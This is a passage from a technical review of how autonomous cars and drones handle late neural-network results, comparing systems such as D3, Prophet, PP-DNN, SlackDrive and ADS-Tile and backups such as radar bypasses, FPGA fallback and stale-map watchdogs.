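The 52 m is calculated from the other three distances, which imply braking at 3.4 m/s² and response times of roughly 0.07 s and 0.57 s. At 7 m/s, if the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car stops in time only with EDet2. The original example uses 12 m, at which the car would also stop with EDet6, with less than a metre to spare. At 17 m/s, the car needs 43 m to stop with EDet2, which can't detect the pedestrian until 40 m, so only EDet6 avoids the collision. Neither detector therefore avoids the collision in both of these cases.

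In *CPT*, Liu, Wang and Shi studied the same trade-off across more than 400 detectors. Slower detectors were more accurate on still images, but less accurate once the researchers allowed for how far the scene moved while the detector ran. The researchers applied one average rate of change to every scene, so although their results seem to favour always using a fast detector, their curve can't show the quiet roads where a slow one would still be more accurate.

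### How D3 sets a deadline and handles a miss

ERDOS is the software that puts D3 into practice, and Pylot is the driving system that Gog and colleagues built on it. For each cycle, the system works as follows:

1. A program called the deadline policy receives the car's speed and the distances to obstacles, and calculates an end-to-end deadline.
2. The policy divides this time among detection, tracking, planning and the other tasks, using stored measurements of how fast and how accurate each version of each task is.
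3. Each task runs the most accurate version that normally finishes in its share. It can also run a fast version in parallel as insurance.
4. If a task overruns its share, ERDOS treats this as an exception, the way ordinary software treats an error, and starts a handler that quickly issues a substitute. A planner's handler might take the previous plan and shift it to the car's current position.
5. The next tasks learn of the miss and can switch to faster versions or start with incomplete input. After several misses, the policy can start a backup mode that brakes or pulls over.

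The handler either aborts the late computation or lets it continue in the background so that its better result is ready for the next cycle.

These mechanisms add little delay. The policy added a median of 0.9 ms to the response time, and handlers started about 0.1 ms after a missed deadline. In simulated driving, 0.6% of cycles missed the end-to-end deadline without handlers, and none did with them. But a cycle that meets its deadline this way may use a substitute instead of a fresh result. In one example, the planner waits 30 ms for the traffic-light data and then plans with the obstacle data alone. The plan is on time, but it ignores any red light until the traffic-light data arrives and the planner revises the plan.

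D3 also assumes that a task can change models quickly. *Programming Abstractions & Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalra, 2024), a dissertation by one of D3's designers, shows that loading a different network onto the GPU can take up to 14 times as long as running it. The dissertation's solution, SuperServe, keeps one large network in memory and uses parts of it as smaller networks. It switches between them in less than a millisecond and needs up to 2.6 times less memory than storing separate networks.

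### Fewer collisions, compared with what?

D3's best-known result is a 68% reduction in collisions over 50 km of difficult simulated driving. Gog and colleagues tested four ways of running Pylot on the same route.

| How Pylot ran | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Each task at a fixed interval based on its worst-case time | 78 |
| Each task as soon as its input arrived | 36 |
| Best fixed deadline, with handlers for misses | 34 |
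| D3, with deadlines that follow the scene | 25 |

The 68% reduction in collisions is the difference between the first row and the last. Of the 53 collisions D3 avoided, 44 were prevented by a fixed deadline and handlers, without adjusting to the scene. Changing the deadline with the scene prevented another nine, leaving 26% fewer collisions than the best fixed deadline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to isolation, which would shorten the worst-case times that made the first schedule so slow.

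Two scenarios show the benefit of the adjustment more clearly. In the first, a person steps out from behind a truck and becomes visible only when the car is 20 m away. In the second, the car has to stop for a traffic jam in which a half-hidden motorcycle is hard to detect. The table lists the speed at which the car hit the person or vehicle, with 0 for no collision.

| Deadline | Person behind truck, car at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, car at 10 m/s |
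|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 m/s |
| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Set by D3 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed deadline works in both scenarios. The fastest setting fails even when speed matters most, because its detector doesn't pick up the person until they are 12 m away.

However, adjusting the computation can do worse than a fixed deadline. When the car was driving at 13 m/s, it hit the person at 8.7 m/s with D3 and at 7.4 m/s with the fixed 200 ms deadline. D3 shortens its deadline only once the person is visible, so it probably lost time running a slower detector first.

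### Prophet: stopping runs that will be late

D3 chooses a version from stored running times, and *CPT* criticises it for still spending time on frames that will miss their deadline anyway. Prophet, the 2022 system that paces several networks so that their results can be fused, tries to recognise such frames halfway through. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, the number of proposed regions shows how much work remains. For an object detector, Liu, Dong and colleagues predict the total time as

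t = (r + α₁ × p + α₀) × λ

Here p is the number of proposals, r is the average time of everything except the second stage, and α₁ and α₀ come from earlier runs. The factor λ compares the current speed of the steady part with its speed in those runs, so it rises when the chip is hot or busy. With r at 25 ms, α₀ at 0, and 0.05 ms per proposal, a frame with 200 proposals should take 35 ms, or 42 ms if the chip is 20% slower than usual. For lane detectors, the formula also has a quadratic term.

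The predictions were off by an average of 0.3 ms for Faster R-CNN, which took 32 ms, and by 2.3 ms for PINet, which took 25 ms. If Prophet predicts that a run will be late, it stops the run and discards the frame. It also makes networks that have fallen behind skip frames, makes networks that are ahead yield the GPU, and slows the camera if all the networks are late.

The results depend heavily on the hardware and the camera rate. The table gives the share of fused results that missed their deadline of 150 or 200 ms under Linux's ordinary scheduler.

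| Set-up | Images per second | Late without Prophet | Late with Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks on one GPU | 30 | 28.7% | 14.6% |
| Three networks on one GPU | 10 | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One GPU for each network | 30 | 5.4% | 0.09% |

The fall to under 1% at the full camera rate required a separate GPU for each network, the most expensive form of isolation. On a shared GPU, slowing the camera to 10 images a second helped more than Prophet did. With Prophet running, slowing the camera also cut the average gap between fused results from 153 ms to 106 ms. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of images, but it suggests that the simplest adjustment is to stop giving the networks more frames than they can finish.

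Liu, Dong and colleagues write that Prophet keeps the gap between fused results within 150 ms, but their measurements with separate GPUs include a gap of 400 ms. They say the system is not meant for a high safety-critical level because it gives no guarantees for the whole chain from sensor to control.

### PP-DNN: processing only the frames and regions that matter

Four years later, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* to try to avoid most of the computation. Their system, PP-DNN, runs the large networks only on "critical" frames. It shrinks each image to 25 by 25 grey pixels and compares it with the previous one using a standard similarity score. A score below 0.95 makes the frame critical. If the images look alike, the frame is still critical if a small tracking network has lost more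 than one object. Certain traffic situations also make a frame critical, as does too long a gap since the last critical frame.

Within a critical frame, PP-DNN processes only the regions that contain tracked objects, either as one large rectangle or as several small ones, whichever needs less arithmetic. How much arithmetic this saves depends on the network. For lane detection and segmentation, the arithmetic shrinks with the area. SSD, a one-stage detector, resizes every input to the same size, so cropping saves no arithmetic. Faster R-CNN enlarges small images before processing them, so some small crops take as much arithmetic as a much larger image.

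Between critical frames, PP-DNN moves the last detected boxes along at the speed the tracker measured and reuses the last lane markings unchanged, so it can give the fusion program results without waiting for the networks. A test on 2,629 recorded images compared the ordinary system, the same system with only a frame dispatcher like Prophet's added, and the full PP-DNN.

| Measurement | Ordinary | Dispatcher only | Full PP-DNN |
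|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with a fused result | 8.6% | 8.1% | 62.5% |
| Average age of the fused result | 1,989 ms | 434 ms | 349 ms |
| Share of objects correctly located | 15% | 56% | 42% |

The reference for the last row is the set of objects that the same detector finds when it has time to process every frame. PP-DNN delivered over seven times as many fused results as the ordinary system, but its large detector ran on only 459 frames, or 17%, so most of the fused results contain boxes that software had moved rather than boxes that the network had just detected. The dispatcher alone produced far fewer results but located more of the objects. On a second set of recordings, the two were almost equal, at 47% and 48%. Most of PP-DNN's gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from skipping outdated frames, an idea it shares with Prophet.

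### Networks that can stop early

PP-DNN and Prophet decide whether to run a network on a frame. Some networks can instead stop partway and still give an answer. Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, distinguish two kinds. A contract network receives a time budget before it starts and may have no valid prediction if interrupted before that time is up. An anytime network has a valid prediction ready whenever it is interrupted.

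Kuhse and colleagues build an anytime version of the YOLO detector by adding extra outputs, called exits, inside the network. YOLO processes an image at three resolutions to find objects of different sizes. An exit that doesn't use all three is much less accurate, and in the usual layout no exit can use all three until about a third of the network has run. They rearrange the layers so that the three resolutions run as parallel branches, which makes an earlier exit possible but slightly lowers final accuracy. Each exit also needs memory and computing time, so they develop a way to choose which exits to keep.

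Their definition requires an anytime network to improve with time on average over many images, but not on every image, so a later exit could miss a pedestrian that an earlier one had found. A network can also give valid answers throughout without being useful, for example by reporting "nothing detected" until it finishes. They measure quality by averaging accuracy over the whole running time, which gives such a network a low score.

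Early stopping can save more time in large driving models that combine images and language, because they are much slower. *AD-EE* (2025) cut the average latency of one seven-billion-parameter model by 58% by stopping before the last layers. In some object categories, the model went from recognising no objects to recognising all of them, which suggests that the full run was failing for some other reason or that the categories held few examples. *DeeAD* (2025) stops the model once its planned trajectory agrees with that of a simple planner. This rule is sensible on an ordinary road, but the large model is there because the simple planner is sometimes wrong. The rule gives no extra protection when an early trajectory repeats the simple planner's mistake.

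Adjusting the computation to the scene doesn't by itself make a network fast enough. *FactorDrive* (2026) uses more reasoning steps when the traffic is complicated, but still took 3.46 s on average on a powerful server GPU. A car at 15 m/s covers 52 m in that time.

### Choosing the amount of work before each run

Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*, use the contract approach for a large model that forecasts the scene and plans the car's path. The model can run at several settings, for instance with more or fewer pieces of each image. Before each run, the software divides the last run's time by the normal time for its setting, which gives a load factor. It keeps a running average μ of this factor and a running estimate σ of how far it strays. A setting with normal time L is allowed if

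L × (μ + κσ) ≤ limit

and the software picks the best allowed setting. The constant κ sets the safety margin.

Suppose three settings normally take 60, 90 and 120 ms, the limit is 130 ms, μ is 1.1 and σ is 0.1. With κ = 2, the padded times are 78, 117 and 156 ms, so the software picks the middle setting. A general inequality from probability theory guarantees that, whatever the distribution, at most 1 run in 5 will exceed this margin of two standard deviations. Guaranteeing at most 1 in 100 requires a κ of about 10, which raises the padded times to about 126, 189 and 251 ms, so only the smallest setting fits. Pei and colleagues instead tune κ on recorded loads, which allows better settings but gives up the guarantee.

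In a test on 4,966 benchmark driving scenes under a varying load, any late plan scored zero. With a limit of 130 ms, SlackDrive scored 76.7 and the best fixed setting scored 63.0. The full model took 226 ms on average, and none of its plans met even a 180 ms limit. When no setting fits the time available, SlackDrive runs the one that needs the least computation, which may still finish late.

A similar method works over a radio link. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sends more detailed data to a remote server when the connection allows it. Within a 100 ms limit and with full bandwidth, the method was about 15% more accurate than the fixed setting with the lowest latency.

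### Deadlines that change with speed

The simplest policy uses only the car's speed. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, set the deadline to the time in which the car could cover a fixed distance s at full acceleration a:

deadline = (−v + √(v² + 2sa)) / a

With a distance s = 20 m and an acceleration a = 2.5 m/s², the deadline is 617 ms at 114 km/h and about 1.3 s at 50 km/h. Yi and colleagues slowed the processor when the car's lower speed allowed more time. In a simulation with speeds from real drives, their method used 46% less energy than a schedule built for the shortest deadline.

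One approach divides the range of deadlines into 24 modes and calculates a schedule for each in advance from worst-case execution times. This combines adjustment with the proofs that supporters of isolation want. Lengthening a deadline is safe, but shortening it causes an unavoidable extra delay, because tasks that have begun a long cycle must finish it. If a task's cycle drops from 100 to 50 ms, the first new data may take 150 ms to get through the task instead of 100 ms. Engineers can calculate the worst such delay beforehand and have the system switch to the shorter mode earlier to allow for it.

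In town, speed alone is a poor basis for deciding how long the computation may take. At 7 m/s the formula allows 2.1 s, and the car would travel almost 15 m before braking. In the example with the replica pedestrian, even 0.57 s was too long when the pedestrian was 10 m away. The formula suits uses such as a convoy of trucks, where the gap to the next vehicle is known, but a street with hidden pedestrians needs a policy like D3's, which also depends on the obstacles.

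### Busy scenes and wrong predictions

An adaptive system is under most strain at a crowded junction, where the trackers, the second stage of the detector and the prediction network all have more to do and the car may also need an answer sooner. If the software responds by choosing a smaller network, it loses accuracy where the most people are at risk. Gog and colleagues argue that an adequate answer on time is better than a more accurate one that comes late. The truck scenario supports them, but the traffic jam supports the concern about accuracy, because the fast settings missed the motorcycle.

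Prophet's predicted inference time grows with the number of proposals, so the frames it abandons tend to be the ones with the most candidate objects. The next frame, 33 ms later, will look much the same and may be abandoned too. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that a late run would only hold up the GPU and delay later frames. That is a good reason to drop an isolated slow frame, but when a crowd stays in view, the car would be better off with a partial result, such as one based on the most promising proposals that fit into the time left.

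Predictions also fail when conditions change suddenly. Prophet's λ and SlackDrive's load factor come from completed runs, so neither accounts for another program's effect on the first frame after it starts. SlackDrive also assumes that contention slows every setting by the same proportion, but settings that use memory and computation differently would slow by different amounts. The clock governors discussed earlier had the same weakness when the memory speed changed. D3's handlers deal best with sudden changes because they need no forecast and start as soon as a task overruns. Running a fast version alongside the accurate one also helps, but it uses some of the capacity that the method was meant to free.

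Two controllers can also use the same spare time. If a clock governor slows the GPU because it was idle for 30 ms, and a model selector picks a larger network because of the same 30 ms, the run will be late even though each decision was reasonable on its own. A car that uses both controllers needs one program to make the two choices together.

### What a skipped frame can hide

When Liu, Shin and colleagues processed only 5 of every 30 frames, the share of objects they located fell sharply in two periods, once while the car was steering hard and once while pedestrians walked nearby. The pedestrians moved so far between processed frames that their earlier bounding boxes no longer covered half of them. The researchers concluded that the software has to choose which frames to process according to the scene, so PP-DNN includes traffic rules and a timer.

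These safeguards are reasonable but incomplete. In one set of recordings, each pixel of the 25 by 25 image covers about 51 by 29 pixels of the original, so a distant pedestrian appearing at the kerb changes only one or two pixels and may not lower the similarity score below 0.95. The published tracker rule requires more than one lost object, so a single new person may not trigger it. The rule for pedestrian crossings may still catch the frame if the small network has recognised the pedestrian. Otherwise, the timer limits how long the person stays unseen, so its length is a safety parameter like any other deadline.

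### Tests on vehicles, recordings and simulators

The designers of these systems tested them in very different ways, and few of the tests let the software's decisions affect the car.

| System | What it processed | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| D3 (Gog and colleagues) | 50 km in a driving simulator | collisions |
| Prophet (Liu, Dong and colleagues) | recorded road images | gaps between fused results, late results |
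| PP-DNN (Liu, Shin and colleagues) | recorded road images | age of results, objects located |
| AnytimeYOLO (Kuhse and colleagues) | everyday photographs | detection accuracy over time |
| SlackDrive (Pei and colleagues) | benchmark driving scenes | quality of plans that were on time |
| Speed-dependent deadlines (Yi and colleagues) | simulated tasks, speeds from real drives | energy use, deadline misses |

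On recordings, the next image is the same whatever the software does, so a missed pedestrian never leads to a collision and a slow plan never brings the car closer to an obstacle. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* makes the same criticism of stoppable detectors in general. The hardware also differed from a car's. Prophet ran on a workstation with four graphics cards, PP-DNN on a server GPU, and D3's simulations on two desktop GPUs, although Gog and colleagues say these resemble the equipment in their own cars.

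Pylot drives real cars, and the detection distances for the replica pedestrian were measured on one, but the collision counts come only from the simulator. No published test seems to have compared the braking of a real vehicle that changes its networks or deadlines in response to traffic with the braking of one on a fixed schedule. A good first test would use the replica pedestrian, because researchers can repeat the same encounter on a test track at several speeds without putting anyone at risk.

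## The case for allowing rare late results with a backup

Adjusting the computation makes late results rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and engineers can hardly prove a worst-case limit on inference time for a GPU. Some therefore accept occasional late results, but they keep the chance small and give the vehicle another way to stay safe when one occurs.

Zhang and colleagues build on this view in their June 2026 paper on ADS-Tile, a scheduler for self-driving car chips. They do not treat the driving software as the final safeguard, and would rather use hardware to handle rare traffic situations than to prevent every late result. By this reasoning, a processor needed only for the slowest run in a million is more useful running a redundant network, which might detect an obstacle that the main network misses.

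### A time limit that most runs meet

ADS-Tile is designed for chips made of many small identical processors, called tiles, each with some memory of its own. A network runs faster on more tiles. Zhang and colleagues limit its latency by

L = W(q) / (c × P) + I(q)

The engineer first chooses q, the share of runs that should finish in time, such as 99%. W(q) is the amount of arithmetic that this share of runs stays under. Engineers measure it on road recordings or in simulations. The network runs on c tiles, each of which does P operations per unit of time, so the first term is the computing time. The second term, I(q), is the memory delay that the same share of runs stays under. It has a fixed part for the distance between the tiles and main memory and a random part for queuing, which grows as memory gets busier.

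Suppose 99% of runs would take at most 600 ms of computation on a single tile, and the 99th percentile of the memory delay is 4 ms. With 30 tiles the limit is 20 + 4 = 24 ms, and with 60 tiles it is 14 ms. Doubling the tiles again saves only another 5 ms, and extra tiles don't shorten the memory delay.

Zhang and colleagues state that a run finishes within L with a probability of at least q. This is exact if the runs with the most arithmetic also have the slowest memory. Otherwise, if q is 99%, 1% of runs could exceed the computing allowance and a different 1% the memory allowance, so probability theory alone guarantees only 98%. Usually, a run that exceeds one allowance is far enough under the other to finish within L.

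Adding up these limits along the whole driving chain reserves more time than the chain usually needs. ADS-Tile recovers some of this time by letting a slow network use time its neighbours have left unused, as long as the whole chain can still meet its deadline. In one comparison, 6.0% of runs were late when tasks shared time, although each task had reserved only its 60th-percentile running time. With fixed slots at the 80th percentile, 8.1% were late. Sharing helped in this test, but both rates are far too high for a car.

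### Why moving tiles costs time

A simpler scheduler would reassign all the tiles whenever a network starts or finishes, so that none is ever idle. But each time, the software has to stop the networks, save their partial results, move the data to other tiles and start again. This takes hundreds of microseconds, 10 to 100 times as long as a CPU needs to switch between tasks.

Dozens of networks, each running 10 to 240 times a second, can trigger thousands of these changes a second. If each change stopped the whole chip for 0.3 ms, 1,000 changes a second would stop it for 0.3 s of every second.

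ADS-Tile divides the chip into partitions, so a change stops only the networks in one partition. It also gives each network just enough tiles to finish on time and keeps the rest free for urgent work. The table shows how many tiles each scheduler needed to meet the deadline.

| Load and deadline | Redistributing all tiles | ADS-Tile |
|---|---|---|
| Light, 100 ms | 225 | 260 |
| Medium, 90 ms | 440 | 300 |
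| Heavy, 80 ms | more than 500 were not enough | 430 |

The simpler scheduler lost 17–44% of the chip's capacity to moving data, while ADS-Tile lost less than 1.2%. Under a light load, the simpler scheduler needed fewer tiles than ADS-Tile, because moves were rare and the partitions only added constraints. These figures come from a simulator, so a real chip could behave differently.

### What one late result in 10,000 means

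Supporters of this view have to decide how often results can be late. In *Partitioned Scheduling for DAG Tasks Considering Probabilistic Execution Time*, Omori, Yano and Azumi (2025) set a maximum chance of missing the deadline for each task. They allow tasks to share a processor core if each stays within its maximum.

In one example from Omori and colleagues, a task starts every 5 ms and normally needs 1 ms, but one run in 100 needs 1,000 ms. On average, it needs 2.2 cores. If the software aborts every run that reaches its deadline, the task needs only 21% of one core, and 1% of its runs fail. This works only if the software can stop a run at any moment, which Omori and colleagues assume but a running GPU kernel doesn't allow.

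Some methods calculate the chance that a series of tasks will be late by treating the tasks' times as independent. Suppose two networks run one after the other, and each takes 10 ms in 99% of runs and 40 ms in the rest. If both must finish within 60 ms, the result is late only when both are slow. With independent delays, this happens in 1 in 10,000 results (0.01 × 0.01). At 10 results a second, one result is late about every 17 minutes. But if the same burst of memory traffic slows both networks, they may always be slow together. One result in 100 is then late, which is one every 10 seconds.

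It also matters whether successive results are late independently of each other. The table below compares independent late results with the clustering that Kang measured on an Orin Nano, where a late run followed another 74% of the time. Both cases assume that 1 in 10,000 results is late.

| Late results in a row | How often, if independent | How often, if 74% of late results are followed by another |
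|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | every 17 minutes | every 64 minutes |
| 2 or more | every 116 days | every 87 minutes |
| 3 or more | every 3,200 years | every 117 minutes |

The last column assumes that the 74% stays the same however long a burst has lasted. Late results would then come in bursts of about four, roughly once an hour. A burst of at least ten would leave the car without a timely result for a second or more. Such a burst would occur about every 16 hours of driving, whereas a designer who assumed that late results were independent would expect never to see one.

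Omori and colleagues handle dependence by starting from pessimistic distributions of execution time, which should be cautious enough to make it safe to assume independence. They take these distributions as given, so the engineer who measures the network has to make sure they are cautious enough.

When run times have fixed limits, analysts usually find the worst case by assuming that all tasks start at the same moment. Takahashi, Yano and Azumi (2025) warn in *Accelerating Probabilistic Response-Time Analysis* that assuming this can lead analysts to underestimate the chance of a missed deadline when run times are random. If runs may overrun, an urgent task from an earlier cycle may still be using the processor, and the usual analysis leaves out that delay.

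### Radar and sonar that bypass the main computer

A backup can use different sensors and bypass the overloaded computer. On PerceptIn's shuttles, six radars and eight sonars measure the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path. Yu and colleagues sent these signals straight to the vehicle's control unit, where they override the planner's commands if an object is too close.

The radar path takes as little as 30 ms, while the main computer takes at least 149 ms. At the shuttle's usual speed of 5.6 m/s, braking alone takes about 4 m. The shuttle can stop for an object 4.1 m away with the radar path, but needs about 5 m when the main computer takes its average time. The radars and sonars cost $4,600 on a $70,000 vehicle and draw 15 W of the 175 W that the self-driving equipment uses.

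Yu and colleagues point out that ordinary redundancy would not give the same protection as the radar path. A second computer running the same software on the same camera images would probably be slow in the same busy scenes, and would overlook the same pedestrian. The radar path protects against both problems because it doesn't use the cameras or the neural networks.

But it can only slow or stop the shuttle, not steer around an obstacle. The distance to the nearest object also doesn't reveal a red light or a cyclist about to cross from the side. The path works best at low speeds, and PerceptIn limits its vehicles to 20 mph (32 km/h). At 15 m/s, the same brakes would need 28 m to stop the vehicle, so the sensors would have to pick out a real obstacle from much farther away.

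The shuttles used their normal path more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the radar path may have been in control up to 10% of the time. That is much more often than the rare emergencies supporters of this view usually have in mind. Yu and colleagues accept this rate as sufficient for their purposes and say that faster computing would mainly give passengers a smoother ride.

### A second processor for runs that will be late

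Another backup replaces a late result with a less accurate one. In *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, Chen, Chen and colleagues connected a Jetson AGX Orin to a board with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. An image classifier took 10.4 ms on the FPGA, and the fastest and slowest of 10,000 runs were only 0.4 ms apart. On the Jetson's GPU, the same classifier averaged 5.1 ms, but its fastest and slowest runs were 12 ms apart, even with nothing else running.

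The system works in four steps:

1. The Jetson sends each image to both processors. The GPU starts its network, and the FPGA only stores the image.
2. When the GPU reaches a chosen point in the network, a small program on the CPU notes the time taken so far. It can also read the chip's load, temperature and clock speed.
3. The program predicts when the GPU will finish.
4. If the prediction is past the deadline, the program stops the GPU and tells the FPGA to run a smaller network on the stored image.

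The designer has to choose when to check. An early check leaves time for an accurate backup network but makes the prediction less reliable. For a classifier with a 16 ms deadline and 76.2% accuracy, the options were as follows.

| Time of the check | Network on the FPGA | Time it takes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 ms | ResNet-50 with 8-bit numbers | 11.7 ms | 75.6% |
| 6.6 ms | MobileNetV2 | 4.5 ms | 71.9% |
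| 11.6 ms | MobileNetV1 | 2.6 ms | 67.8% |
| 13.8 ms | compressed MobileNetV1 | 0.7 ms | 51.9% |

Checking at 11.6 ms worked best when the classifier ran alone. Chen and colleagues also tested an object detector and a network for lidar data, with deadlines that 10–20% of runs would miss without the backup. The backup cut late runs to between 0.5% and 1.7%. Even 0.5% is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example, though a car would presumably have looser deadlines.

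This backup helps with slow GPU runs whatever their cause, as long as the delay shows by the time of the check. It can't help if the camera image arrives late. The CPU that raises the alarm is also part of the Jetson, so an overloaded CPU could delay both the alarm and the network. The FPGA is on its own board, so the Jetson's memory traffic doesn't reach it. Que, Liu and Yao (2026) found in *FALCON* that on a chip where an FPGA and a CPU shared memory, heavy CPU traffic slowed one FPGA operation from a median of 52.5 ms to 65.1 ms, and to 88.7 ms at worst.

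Chen and colleagues argue that better GPU scheduling can't replace the backup, because none of the methods they tried met the deadlines of three networks at once. But their deadlines correspond to about 150, 60 and 30 runs a second. At those rates the three networks need about 2.4 times as much GPU time as is available, so no scheduler could have succeeded. A backup processor can handle occasional late runs but can't make up for a computer that is too small.

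### A slow model beside a fast one

Large models that reason about a scene in words are too slow to run for every steering command. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs such a model less often, alongside a faster network. The slow model, with about four billion parameters, interprets the scene and stores its intermediate results. The fast one, with 1.6 billion, plans the car's path from the newest camera and lidar data, reusing the stored results until new ones arrive.

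Running both models for every plan takes 117.3 ms, and reusing the stored results cuts this to 37 ms. On recorded drives, using scene results that were one second old increased the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path from 32.2 to 32.4 cm.

This design keeps a late reasoning model from delaying steering. If someone steps into the road, the fast network still has the current images. But the reasoning model's contribution can be a second out of date, which matters if a police officer has just begun to wave traffic through. Such moments would barely affect an average over recorded drives. Huang and colleagues also tested AutoMoT in a driving simulator, but they report comparing fresh and old scene results only on recordings, where a poor plan has no consequences.

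The fast network has no backup of its own and can still be late. The 37 ms figure includes no time for the slow model in steps that reuse stored results, so it probably leaves out the delay when both models run at once. This delay could be large on a chip where the models share memory. Zhang and Ma measured a similar conflict, in which a language model made robot tasks take up to 2.5 times as long.

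### A flight controller that allows for uneven timing

A drone's software can also tolerate delay better if it knows how long the delay was. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, built a small network that flies a quadrotor between obstacles using lidar. Like many control networks, it keeps a memory of recent events, which it updates at every step:

new memory = α × old memory + (1 − α) × new target, with α = e^(−r × Δt)

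The new target comes from the latest sensor data, Δt is the actual time since the last step, and r sets how fast old information fades. The network raises r near sudden obstacles. If r is 5 per second, the network keeps 85% of its old memory after a normal step of 33 ms, but only 37% after a delayed step of 200 ms. A network with Δt fixed at 33 ms would still keep 85% after the delayed step, although the drone has moved six times as far.

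In simulated flights at 4 m/s, the update rate switched between 30 Hz and 5 Hz every two seconds. The drone completed 14 of 20 flights when the network received the true Δt and 7 of 20 when it used a fixed 33 ms. An existing type of network that adapts to the time step also completed 14, so most of the benefit seems to come from measuring the delay rather than from the new design.

This method can't replace missing information. Every network in the test failed at five updates a second with a new lidar scan only at every fifth update. The drone flew 4 m between scans, among obstacles about 1 m apart. Huang and colleagues also report that the success rate falls at high speed, and falls sharply with fast-moving obstacles because the network doesn't predict their motion.

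All 20 indoor flights of a real quadrotor at 2 m/s succeeded. That is encouraging, but 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The network typically took 2.5 ms on the onboard computer, but about one run in 20 took 27 ms or more, which is most of a 33 ms step.

### A result that is on time but old

The simplest backup repeats the last result. *FALCON*, by Que and colleagues, does this even though it argues that a car that brakes for pedestrians must get an answer in time on every frame. A watchdog program monitors the network that maps the space around the car. If a new map is late, the watchdog shifts the previous one to match the car's movement, marks it as stale and sends it on.

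In three tests of 100,000 frames each, every frame had a map no later than 10.2 ms after the 100 ms deadline. The watchdog stepped in 421 times, about once every 71 seconds at ten frames a second. The tests used a simpler stand-in for the mapping network because the full system takes about 1.3 s per frame on that board.

The old map keeps known obstacles in place, but it doesn't contain a pedestrian who first appeared in the missing frame. Que and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why the old map is marked as stale. The planner could use the mark to slow down. If it treated the old map as new, it would finish on time but produce a wrong result. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize schedulers that drop late tasks and reuse old data, because later programs in the chain then act on stale information.

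Reusing the previous map once delays detection of a new object by only 0.1 s. The risk grows if late results come in bursts, because each repeat adds another 0.1 s. Engineers can limit the delay by triggering a stronger response after a fixed number of consecutive repeats, such as slowing the car or switching to the radar path. An average miss rate isn't enough to set that number, so they also need to measure how long bursts last.

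### When the same overload reaches the backup

A backup is most valuable when its failures are unrelated to the main system's. Suppose the main computer needs its backup once an hour, and the backup fails in 1 in 1,000 uses for unrelated reasons. Both then fail about once in 1,000 hours of driving. If a shared cause, such as a hot trunk or a weak power supply, also disables the backup in 1 in 10 uses, both fail about once in 10 hours.

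The shared FPGA shows this problem on a small scale. When it protected three networks at once, it could run only one backup network at a time, and any request that arrived while it was busy failed. About 14% of the classifier's requests failed this way. The detector's backup network takes 68 ms, long enough for four of the classifier's deadlines to pass. Chen and colleagues chose the check times with a simulation in which each network requests its backup at random. In a real car, a slow clock or a crowded junction could make all three networks request backups at once.

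Backups outside the car can also run out of capacity. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Requests spiked, and the backlog delayed some responses. If 1,000 cars each ask for a minute of help once an hour at random times, about 17 requests are open at any moment. If they all ask within the same five minutes, about 200 are. The onboard computers were not at fault in San Francisco, but the same arithmetic applies when late results trigger the requests.

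Supporters can reply that the problem comes from what the backup shares with the main system. PerceptIn's radar path has its own sensors and doesn't use the main computer, so a crowded scene doesn't slow it down. An FPGA could reserve time for the most critical network, or each critical network could have its own FPGA. These changes would leave some hardware idle, which the approach was meant to avoid, but a small backup needs much less idle hardware than a full-size network.

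### When stopping is the danger

The argument for tolerating late results assumes that the car can always fall back on a controlled stop. Fortune (2025) reported that in the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. That is hard to arrange if the software treats each car as independent.

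Zhang and colleagues say the emergency function stops the car "in its path", which on a motorway means in a traffic lane. If 1 in 10,000 results were late and the car stopped for each one, it would stop about every 17 minutes.

The reply is to make stopping the last of several steps, as D3 does by braking or pulling over only after repeated missed deadlines. These steps make emergency stops rarer, but the car needs a plan that is still good enough to reach the roadside, and the overload may prevent it from making one.

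A drone has even fewer options. It can't simply stop, because hovering requires constant control of the rotors and usually a recent position estimate, and landing requires clear ground below. If the flight controller shares a computer with the neural networks, an overload can affect both. A separate flight-controller board, like the one on the small forest quadrotor, avoids this problem.

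## How much delay a car or a drone can tolerate

The three approaches differ partly because their supporters disagree about how much harm a late result does. If a single late result can cause a crash, a car needs isolation and a proven limit on inference time. If the harm depends on the scene, software can adjust to the scene. If the harm is usually small, a rare late result may be acceptable with a backup. Engineers can calculate part of the harm from mechanics, and tests on simulated and real vehicles help them estimate the rest.

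### Stopping a car in time

The stopping distance in D3's pedestrian example has two parts. During the delay T, from the sensor reading until the brakes act, the vehicle keeps its speed v and travels v × T. It then slows down at a rate a, which takes a time v/a at an average speed of v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). It stops in time if

v × T + v²/(2a) ≤ D

where D is the distance to the obstacle when a sensor first captures it.

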